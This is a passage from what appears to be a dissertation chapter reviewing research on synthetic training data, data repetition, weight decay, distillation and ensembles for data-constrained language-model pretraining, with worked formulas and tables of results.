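The closest parallel to a text synthesiser is an image generator. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, to make new versions of the training images that a classifier was slow to learn. Adding noise to each of these images and then removing it with the model kept the object but changed the incidental detail. Doing this for only 30 to 40 per cent of the images improved results by up to 2.8 per cent, and worked better than doing it for all of them. Repeating the difficult originals more than once did harm, because the network also learned their incidental detail. If text behaves similarly, new versions of a document should help more than further repeats of it.

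Many image generators have trained on far more images than the classifier, so their output can carry outside information. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, prevented this by training each generator only on the classifier's own training images. Yang placed the same restriction on synthesised text. Kua and Song tested four generators and four classifiers on six image datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with one added image for every real one.

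| Classifier | Real images only | With images from a weak generator | With images from a strong generator | With ordinary altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| ViT | 58.7 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 |

The strong generator helped the three weaker classifiers more than ordinary alterations did, but made the best one slightly worse. The weak generator, whose images were blurry, lowered the best classifier's score by four points. Because Kua and Song fixed the number of epochs, adding images also lengthened training, so part of the gain over real images alone may come from the extra training steps. With eight added images for every real one, the gains were much larger, but ordinary alterations also produced most of them.

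The effect of having less real data depended on the classifier. With a fifth of the real images, adding images from the strong generator raised ResNet-18's score from 51.1 to 55.4 per cent, even though the generator also had less data to train on and its images were less like real ones. With all the real images, the same method lowered the score, as would be expected if synthetic images reduce variance but add bias. ConvNeXt-V2 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.4 points with a fifth of the images and 9.5 with all of them. The larger gain may come from a better generator, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the generator's quality from that of the amount of real data.

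The experiment also cannot show how much of the benefit comes from new versions of the training images and how much from the generators' design, as Kua and Song acknowledge. No outside images reached the classifier, but people chose that design, and it includes assumptions about what images look like. The same uncertainty applies when one language model writes training text for another.

### Where the comparison with vision breaks down

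A synthesiser can make errors that a well-chosen flip cannot. For example, it might change the dose when rewriting a report on a drug trial as a lesson for students. How often this happens has to be measured, but the regression formula shows why it matters. Noise disappears from the formula's middle term only because it averages to zero. A mistake that the synthesiser makes repeatedly does not average out, so generating more documents reinforces it. Crude alterations such as masking random tokens also damage text, but they do not replace it with a consistent false statement.

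The other difference is in what the model learns. An image classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. Adding mirrored photographs changes the images it trains on but need not change the right label for any of them. A language model learns the probability of the text itself, so adding a different kind of text changes its target. At λ = 0.6, a model with unlimited capacity and data would learn a distribution that is 62.5 per cent real text and 37.5 per cent synthesised text. If the synthesiser tends to produce short sentences, the model will too, even if every synthesised sentence is true.

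This shift would barely raise an ideal model's loss on real text. Suppose that documents, as well as tokens, are 62.5 per cent real. A model that fitted the mix perfectly would give any real document at least 62.5 per cent of its true probability, so its total loss on the document would rise by at most ln(1/0.625), or 0.47. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0005 per token. The opening lines would usually show whether the document was real, and the model could predict the rest accordingly.

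Real models have limited capacity and use the same weights for real and synthesised text, so synthesised text can do them more harm. Researchers have estimated this harm by fitting scaling laws to experiments with rewritten text. Separating the two sources perfectly would not be ideal, because synthesised text can correct a model's predictions about real text only to the extent that the model treats the two alike. Treating them alike also lets the synthesiser's errors affect those predictions.

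The penalty, KL(q‖m), also has a gap. It averages over text that the synthesiser writes, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions for text the synthesiser never produces. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk explored this problem for classifiers in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), assuming that every synthetic example has the right label. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they deliberately built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5 per cent of the synthetic images but 99.25 per cent of the real ones. Among classifiers that they trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones too. Keeping real text in the training data, as Yang proposed, reduces the risk further, because the loss on real text still covers what the synthesiser leaves out.

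### Trading bias against variance

One prediction is enough to show how the trade works. Suppose a certain word follows a certain phrase with true probability 0.3, but the synthesiser uses it with probability 0.2. The phrase occurs n times in the corpus. A model that fitted the real text perfectly would predict the observed frequency, which has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/n = 0.21/n. If the model fits a mix with weight λ instead, and cannot tell the two sources apart, its expected squared error is

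(0.21/n + λ² × 0.1²)/(1 + λ)²

The first term is variance, which the synthesised text reduces. The second is squared bias, which comes from the 0.1 gap between the synthesiser and the truth. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives a best weight of 21/n.

| Occurrences of the phrase | Squared error, real text only | Squared error at λ = 0.6 | Best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0096 | 2.1 |
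| 91 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.02 |

At ten occurrences, adding the synthesised text more than halves the error. At 91 it has no net effect, and at 1,000 the mix's error is about seven times that of real text alone. A single corpus contains both rare and common phrases, so one mixing weight can improve predictions about the rare ones and harm predictions about the common ones. With a better synthesiser, whose gap is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the mix would help up to about 9,100 occurrences.

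Shidani and colleagues reached a similar result for a flexible form of regression. They added a penalty for the squared distance between the fitted function and a generator's function. If the generator's function is zero everywhere, this becomes ordinary ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. In that sense, weight decay resembles synthetic data from a generator that always outputs zero. The best penalty strength falls as real data accumulates and as the generator moves further from the truth. The best number of synthetic examples still rises with the number of real ones, but more slowly.

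They tested the prediction on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They trained a network to mark lesions, using 100 real scans plus synthetic images, and varied the ratio of synthetic to real images from 1:4 to 8:1. The network's error fell and then rose as they added synthetic images, and the curve was sharper when the images were less realistic. But the generator had learned from real scans outside the network's training set, so some of the benefit probably came from new information rather than regularisation.

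The formula is also hard to use for choosing a mix in practice. In one calculation with real data, it gave a ratio of about two synthetic examples for every real one. After a routine rescaling of the data, the ratio fell to 0.12. Shidani and colleagues name this sensitivity as a limitation.

The calculation for the phrase treats the synthesiser's probability as fixed, but Yang's method trains the synthesiser on the same corpus, so that probability partly reflects chance patterns in the corpus. If the synthesiser had only memorised how often the word followed the phrase, its output would repeat that frequency and the mix would change nothing, whatever the value of λ. The mix can reduce the error only if the synthesiser predicts better than the raw frequency does, for instance by using what it has learned from related passages elsewhere in the corpus.

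## How text containing no new information can still improve a model

A synthesiser that has learned only from the corpus can draw only on what the model being trained could learn from the corpus directly. It is not obvious why text computed from the corpus should teach the model anything more, and a theorem from information theory seems to show that it can't.

### The data-processing inequality

Let W stand for the facts about the world that a model should learn, X for the corpus, and S for text synthesised from X. The mutual information I(W; X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about W. The data-processing inequality states that

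I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X)

for any S that a program computes from X, with or without random numbers. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out, this appears to leave synthetic data with no value beyond that of the model and text it came from. Training on the corpus and the synthesised text together does not get round the problem, because

I(W; X, S) = I(W; X) + I(W; S | X)

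and the last term is zero. For a learner that already has X, the only unknown left in S is the random numbers that the synthesiser drew, which have nothing to do with the world.

Suppose ten tosses of a bent coin give seven heads, and a program then simulates 1,000 more tosses with a 70 per cent chance of heads. A statistician who knew where the simulated tosses came from would ignore them and estimate the chance of heads as 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. Someone who mistook them for real tosses would calculate a standard error of 0.014, ten times too small.

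The inequality doesn't apply if the synthesiser has also learned from other text, since S then depends on more than X. Where it does apply, it limits what an ideal learner with unlimited computation could extract. A language model falls far short of that ideal, so it may miss much of what its corpus contains.

### What a limited learner can use

An encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, provided the person intercepting it has unlimited time to break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is doing the predicting. Choose a family V of predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any of them can reach on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest they can reach when they do see it. The usable information is the difference:

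I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation on the inputs can increase usable information. Let a and b be two fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Given a and b, it can do no better than guess, so its loss is 0.69 with or without them. The usable information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 0.69. Adding the product ab as a third input lets a weighted sum separate the two cases, since Y = a + b − 2ab. The usable information then rises to 0.69, while the mutual information stays the same.

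*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the data-processing inequality still holds. This is more exact than the description by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, who say that gains from text containing no new information violate the inequality.

A language model trained on a fact stated in one order can fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name. The paraphrases didn't help, since they all kept the original order,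 and neither did adding other facts in both orders. Yet models can easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt.

The training method causes this, because learning to predict the next token adjusts the model's predictions for B after A without necessarily changing its predictions for A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a test where Llama scored zero.

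Changing the text can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and then with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. The reversed copies add no facts, but these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text with the same amount of computation. These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about next-token training than about how often current models fail in this way.

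Usable information does not quite capture this case, because it is defined for a learner that finds the best predictor in its family. GPT-3 has ample capacity to store a fact in both directions, but its training doesn't get it to do so.

### Measuring what there is to learn

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for training data, which they named epiplexity. It considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and picks the one that minimises

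|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is the remaining randomness. A good pseudorandom generator, for example, can stretch a short seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could recover the seed, but for a fast program, the string is almost entirely random and has little learnable structure.

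Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from its starting state, and estimated epiplexity from how far and for how long the loss fell during training. The models learned the pattern from one rule almost at once and made no progress on another. On a third, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as computation increased, which indicates much more structure. The three programs were almost identical and took equally little computation to run.

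Finzi and colleagues therefore advise makers of synthetic data to avoid transformations that a short, fast program can undo. Word reversal is one of these, yet models still improved from it. This suggests that training limits a network more tightly than computing time alone does. The definition can account for this, because Finzi and colleagues allow the programs to be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach.

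Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task, so a high score for synthesised documents would not show that training on them lowers the loss on human writing.

### EntiGraph: writing out the links

Reversing sentences repairs one known weakness. A more general approach is to write out many connections that a document implies but does not spell out. EntiGraph, the method that expanded a small set of books in an earlier chapter of the dissertation, does this. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, describe two steps:

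1. A language model lists the entities in a document, such as its people, objects and concepts. For an article on dentistry these might include fluoride and enamel.
2. For many pairs and triples of entities, the model takes the document and writes about how those entities relate within it.

The variety comes from the number of combinations. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

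The corpus was 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens based on these, about 350 times as much text. Yang and colleagues then further trained Llama 3 8B for two epochs on this text, mixed with some general text. They tested it on 4,609 questions about the books, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Access to the books during the test | Accuracy (per cent) |
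| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the original books | None | 38.2 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | None | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Passages from a search system | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | Passages from a search system | 62.6 |

Training on the books themselves slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Training on EntiGraph text raised it four fifths as much as letting the model look things up. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthesised tokens. Plain paraphrases of the books improved it much more slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

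They explained the pattern with a toy model. It has V entities, and the source text states a relation between any ordered pair with probability λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated links to others. The trained model memorises the relations it trains on and infers no others, so if the source only links A to B and B to C, it cannot state how A relates to C. At each step, the synthesiser picks a pair at random and looks for a chain of stated links between them. If there is one, it writes out how the first entity relates to every entity along the chain.

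For large V, the share of pairs that the model can eventually learn is close to

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and the limit is about 63 per cent. With 10,000 entities, the source contains only 0.02 per cent of the pairs. At first almost every step adds something new. Later the synthesiser increasingly picks pairs it has already covered, so the gains slow and level off. Synthesis cannot link entities that no chain connects. The resulting formula fits the measured accuracies, although these had not levelled off at 455 million tokens.

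In the toy model, the trained model memorises everything and improves because it has more true statements to memorise, not because of regularisation. EntiGraph is therefore evidence that rearranging a corpus can help, but through a different mechanism from the one in Yang's fourth premise. Its test also measured recall of particular books, not general loss on unseen text.

The use of GPT-4, an outside model, further weakens the experiment as evidence that a model can improve itself. To check how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, and generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy rose at the same rate with each doubling of the text as it had with GPT-4, but from a lower starting point. This suggests that most of the benefit of additional text comes from the books. But Llama had also been trained extensively on other data, including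 training to follow instructions.

Synthetic data can improve a model even when the synthesiser that writes it is no more capable than the model trained on it. The synthesiser has the source document in its prompt, and models can draw conclusions from text in the prompt that they fail to draw from memory, as the reversal experiments showed. EntiGraph works from one document at a time, whereas the bootstrapped method in Yang's dissertation learns to write one document from a related one. A later chapter explains this method by assuming that related documents share an underlying concept.

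### Why a student can beat an identical teacher

A network can improve by training on another network's output even when that output doesn't rearrange any facts. In self-distillation, a developer trains one network, then trains a second of the same design to match the first one's predictions on the same examples. The second often does better on unseen examples, even though all it gets from the first is predictions on data it could have been trained on directly.

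Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out why this happens in a form of regression that penalises complicated functions. The training inputs determine a set of patterns, each with a strength d, and any set of target values is a weighted sum of these patterns. Fitting with a penalty of strength c multiplies each pattern by

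d/(c + d)

which leaves strong patterns nearly intact and shrinks weak ones. A student that trains on the teacher's predictions applies the same shrinkage a second time. The table gives the fraction of each pattern that survives. It keeps c at 0.1 in both rounds for simplicity, whereas Mobahi and colleagues adjust it each time to reach a fixed training error.

| Strength of pattern | Teacher | Student | Single model with c = 0.3 |
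| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

Compared with a model with a stronger penalty, the student keeps more of the strongest pattern and less of the weakest, so it regularises more selectively. It will generalise better if the weak patterns are mostly chance, but will lose real detail if they carry any. Further rounds eventually shrink every pattern, so a few may reduce overfitting while more lead to underfitting. In this account, the teacher's predictions help only because regularisation acts on them again. With c = 0, the student would copy the teacher exactly and gain nothing.

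This closely fits Yang's idea of a data-dependent regulariser, since the patterns and their strengths come from the training inputs. But it may not be the main reason self-distillation works in neural networks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, tried self-distillation on image classifiers that work much like this kind of regression and generally found no benefit, although ordinary neural networks did benefit.

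Their explanation is that images usually contain several clues to the right answer. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, and most photographs show all of them. A network quickly learns one clue, such as wheels, and can then classify most of the training images. It memorises the few that remain, such as cars seen from the front, without learning about headlights. Another network with different random starting weights might learn headlights first. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of many such networks, covers all the clues.

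The teacher's predictions show which clues it uses to recognise a class. If it recognises cars by their headlights, it might give a photograph of a cat a small probability of being a car because the cat's eyes resemble headlights. A student has to learn about headlights to reproduce that probability, while its own starting weights may lead it to learn about wheels. It can then use both clues, like an ensemble of two networks. For a simplified network and data with two clues per class, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single network's error is about 0.5μ, where μ depends on the problem. Self-distillation lowers the error to at most 0.26μ, and a large ensemble lowers it to at most 0.01μ.

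The proof depends on the data having this structure. In experiments on artificial data without it, ensembles did not improve accuracy. Text plausibly has many redundant clues too, but the theorem concerns classifiers trained on a teacher's full probabilities. A synthesised document contains only the tokens the teacher generated.

### Repeating the process

Learning from a model's own output can help for one round but do harm over many. Shumailov and colleagues, among others, found that when each new model trains on the previous one's text, the models get progressively worse until they are useless, which is known as model collapse. In much of that work, each generation's synthetic data replaced the data before it.

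In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with model-generated text and adding that text to the existing data. They used a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories and models of 9 to 125 million parameters. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and used it to generate as much text as the original collection contained. When the new text replaced the old, loss on held-out stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth generation one model was producing words like "possibilitant". When they added the new text to all the earlier text, loss stayed level or fell.

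Estimating an average shows why keeping the data matters. Suppose the first generation averages a batch of real measurements and then simulates a new batch of the same size around its estimate. Each batch brings an independent error with variance v. If every generation uses only the latest batch, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is nv. If generation i averages all i batches so far, its estimate is

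mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ/i

where eᵢ is the error in the newest batch. The variance is then v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression.

Even if each generation simulates a larger dataset than the last, the variance grows without limit when all earlier data is discarded, though only as fast as the logarithm of the number of generations. Similarly, the language models still got worse, but more slowly, when the synthetic collection grew without the original stories.

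In the averaging example, keeping the real data stops the error from growing without limit, but the simulated measurements never improve on the first estimate, which had variance v. The data-processing inequality implies that they can't help an estimator that already uses its data perfectly. The language models did sometimes improve, possibly because they trained for more steps as text accumulated. The "real" stories they trained on were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

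Keeping the data did not work equally well everywhere, either. For one type of image generator, error still rose slowly, and earlier work with a different design and a much smaller dataset had found rapid decline even when real images remained. Yang's proposal keeps the corpus, so the worst form of collapse is not a strong objection to it. The more relevant risk is that adding too much synthetic data raises the error again, as Shidani and colleagues later found within a single generation.

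### Useful data from no corpus

The methods so far all start from human data, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses none. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner trains to predict the bytes those programs output when run.

Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator more for sequences that would change the learner's weights substantially and in a similar direction to the change that had built up over the latter half of training so far. Sequences that the learner has mastered get little reward because they barely change its weights, and random ones get little because they change the weights in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty instead would fail, because random bytes are as difficult as possible and the learner learns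 nothing from them.

The learner never trained on human text, but its loss on web text fell predictably as computation increased. The learner also improved on images, speech and music. Progress was much slower when the programs came from a fixed random source instead of a trained generator. The trained generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average.

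To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in the Hoffmann formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world, such as who composed a certain opera. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as copying, nesting and recursion, found in many kinds of data. Self-play can increase only D_u. Under this interpretation, methods such as EntiGraph mainly increase the effective D_c, by helping a model absorb more of the facts in its corpus. The equation is an interpretation of the results, and D_c and D_u were not measured separately.

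The corpus doesn't limit how much universal structure a computer can generate, but it also doesn't shape what the generator produces. Self-play is therefore not a data-dependent regulariser in Yang's sense, and its success shows that synthetic data can help for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Cowsik and colleagues used human data only to choose settings such as the learning rate, based on the loss on web text and DNA. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

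They also tested whether self-play helps when a fixed corpus is available. They trained one set of networks from random weights and another from weights produced by self-play, repeating the same data until progress stopped and tuning weight decay separately for each set. The self-play networks learned faster throughout. On images, they finished after 421 million tokens, counting repeats, while the others took 588 million. But the gap in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison left out the computation spent on self-play. A developer who is short of text but has computation to spare would benefit more from a lower final loss than from finishing sooner.

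## Experiments on repeating a fixed corpus with stronger regularisation

A developer without synthesised documents can still repeat the corpus and regularise more strongly. This is the baseline that synthesised documents have to beat, and its results also indicate how much standard training fails to learn from the same corpus.

### The falling value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the Hoffmann law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller effective number, on the assumption that a token loses some of its value with each repeat. For U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first epoch, the effective number is

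D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R*, estimated at about 15, sets how fast repeated text loses value. With that estimate, four epochs on the corpus are worth as much as one epoch on a corpus of unique text 3.7 times as large. The multiple rises to 10.5 at 16 epochs and 14.9 at 40, and it can never exceed 16, however long training continues.

They also tested four epochs directly by training a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

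Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way once a model is too large for its corpus. Under their formula, loss levels off but never rises as epochs or parameters increase. Loss did rise in some of their runs, and the formula greatly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. They left the rise out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

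Kim and colleagues rejected this formula for standard training because their own runs overfitted. They noted that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it. The expectation about regularisation was right, but the regularisation has to be far stronger than usual.

### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. For each of four model sizes, they adjusted the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay until changing any one of them no longer improved the result. The table compares these settings with the best number of epochs they found at the usual weight decay of 0.1.

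| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs at that weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

With the stronger weight decay, every model could usefully train for twice as many epochs, and loss fell with each increase in size. The four results fit the curve

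L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under standard training. This is a fairly safe extrapolation, since the curve is already down to about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters.

Ensembles lowered the loss further. Their members trained on the same corpus and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. As the number of members grows, the estimated loss falls towards 3.34, or towards 3.27 if each member trains with less weight decay and for more epochs. Those settings are worse for a model used alone, but Kim and colleagues suggest that slight overfitting may help the members of an ensemble learn different clues.

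The estimated loss for the best combination relies on two successive extrapolations. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of ensembles with one to five members and took its limit as the number of members grew. They then fitted a curve through the four limits and estimated a loss of 3.17 for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. To estimate data efficiency, they also trained standard models on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

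| Method | Estimated best loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best models actually trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last column comes from a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models, so it needs no extrapolation in model size or number of ensemble members.

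The conversion from loss to text explains why modest changes in loss produce such large factors. In the fitted curves, loss approaches a floor of about 1.9 as the corpus grows, and the gap above the floor shrinks as the corpus size to the power 0.235. The data efficiency of a method with loss L is then approximately

((3.75 − 1.9)/(L − 1.9))^(1/0.235)

This gives factors of 2.2 for a loss of 3.43 and 5.0 for a loss of 3.17, close to those reported. Changing the random seeds moved the estimated limits for single models by up to 0.02, and an error of that size changes the data efficiency by 6 or 7 per cent. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty, especially for ensembles.

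Kim and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of exam-style questions they had not looked at while choosing methods. The best ensemble scored 9 per cent higher on average than the best model without the stronger regularisation, so the improvement extended beyond the loss.

### How far these results are from frontier scale

The gains were similar on all four corpora, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for the three methods also had nearly the same floor and exponent, which would make the data efficiency the same at any corpus size. But the tests cover only an eightfold range, and the 30 trillion tokens in the earlier worked example are about 19,000 times the largest corpus tested.

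The experiments also simulate a more extreme data shortage. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was 140 times too big for its 200-million-token corpus. A model with 10 trillion parameters and 30 trillion distinct tokens would be only about seven times too big. The factor of five is based on the best loss each method could reach with unlimited computation and a free choice of model size, so the gain for a particular frontier model could be much smaller.

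Kim and colleagues also took a larger model already trained on ordinary text, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 24 per cent to 31 per cent with settings from earlier work, to 36 per cent with smaller batches and repeated text, and to 41 per cent with an ensemble of eight models. Training on the full 73 billion tokens with the earlier settings gave 39 per cent, but they did not retune the training for the full corpus, so the comparison favours the new methods. Stronger weight decay didn't help here, so the best setting for one kind of training may not suit another.

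### Distilling the gains into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids this by training one new model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble write text without a prompt, then trained a student with 300 million parameters on a mix of that text and the original corpus. The best 300-million-parameter model trained directly on the corpus had a loss of 3.57. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, so the student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

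Kim and colleagues also tried self-distillation, with a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher. The student reached a loss of about 3.43, below the teacher's 3.57 and about the same as the estimated limit for an infinitely large model trained directly. The conversion formula above gives a data efficiency of roughly 1.5 for the directly trained model, 2.2 for the self-distilled one and 2.7 for the one distilled from the ensemble.

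This is better evidence for Yang's fourth premise than the EntiGraph results, because no outside model was used and the teacher's text still lowered held-out loss more than tuned weight decay alone did. The result fits theories that a student regularises its teacher's predictions or learns clues that the teacher missed. But it doesn't show that Yang's method is needed, because these teachers generated text without starting from an existing document.

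### Why larger models overfit sooner

Kim and colleagues' larger models needed more weight decay and fewer epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* accounts for this pattern by adding an overfitting penalty to the Hoffmann law. In its simplest form, with R again the number of repeats, the law is

L(N, U, R) = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones in the data term, but each repeat increases the penalty, by more when the model has more parameters per distinct token. P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. The evidence comes from hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for at most 16 epochs.

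Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of epochs:

1 + R = (βB × U^(1−β)/(P × N))^(1/(1+β))

The best number of epochs falls as the model grows and rises as P shrinks. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut P by about 70 per cent. If β is 0.37, as in the corrected Hoffmann law, and the other constants stay the same, this cut multiplies the best number of epochs by about 2.4. Kim and colleagues, using different models and different text, found that it doubled at every size.

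A fuller version of the law has three more constants and allows each extra epoch to be more harmful than the one before. It gives larger models and fewer epochs than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the penalty law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model's loss was 0.09 lower.

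Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing epochs faster than parameters as computation grows. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* attributes the disagreement to their use of constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variance in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99 per cent. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

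Strong weight decay slightly raises the loss in a single epoch, so it helps only when there is enough compute to repeat the text. With 250 million distinct tokens, it was predicted to start lowering the loss at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. At three times that amount, the best choices under the law were 3 billion parameters and two epochs with the usual weight decay, or 1 billion parameters and six epochs with the stronger one. The smaller model's loss was 0.13 lower.

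Experiments without weight decay show more directly how the best number of epochs depends on model size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on the same 1 billion tokens of web text. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave every model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

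That ratio is close to the 3 tokens per parameter in the worked example. If the pattern held at frontier scale, a model with 10 trillion parameters could train for about four epochs on 30 trillion tokens before its loss began to rise, even without weight decay. Yang's argument depends on large models overfitting when they train repeatedly on the same corpus, and on this evidence they would, but only after several epochs. The best number of epochs was lower for computer code than for web text, between 2.5 and 3.1.

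Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each model with others of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in short runs and about ten in the longest. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare ended with a higher loss than training for a single epoch on the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot produce this result because it never gives repeated text a negative value.

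The order of repeats also matters. Training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. At four bytes per token, this is an increase of about 1.3 nats per token, the usual unit of loss.

### Altering the text during training

Chen and colleagues tested their text alterations on a model with 150 million parameters and a corpus of 75 million tokens. They altered the text only during training and measured loss on unaltered text, read from left to right.

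| Alteration | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch at which it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15 per cent of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Mask 15 per cent of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Predict half the texts from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, each equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
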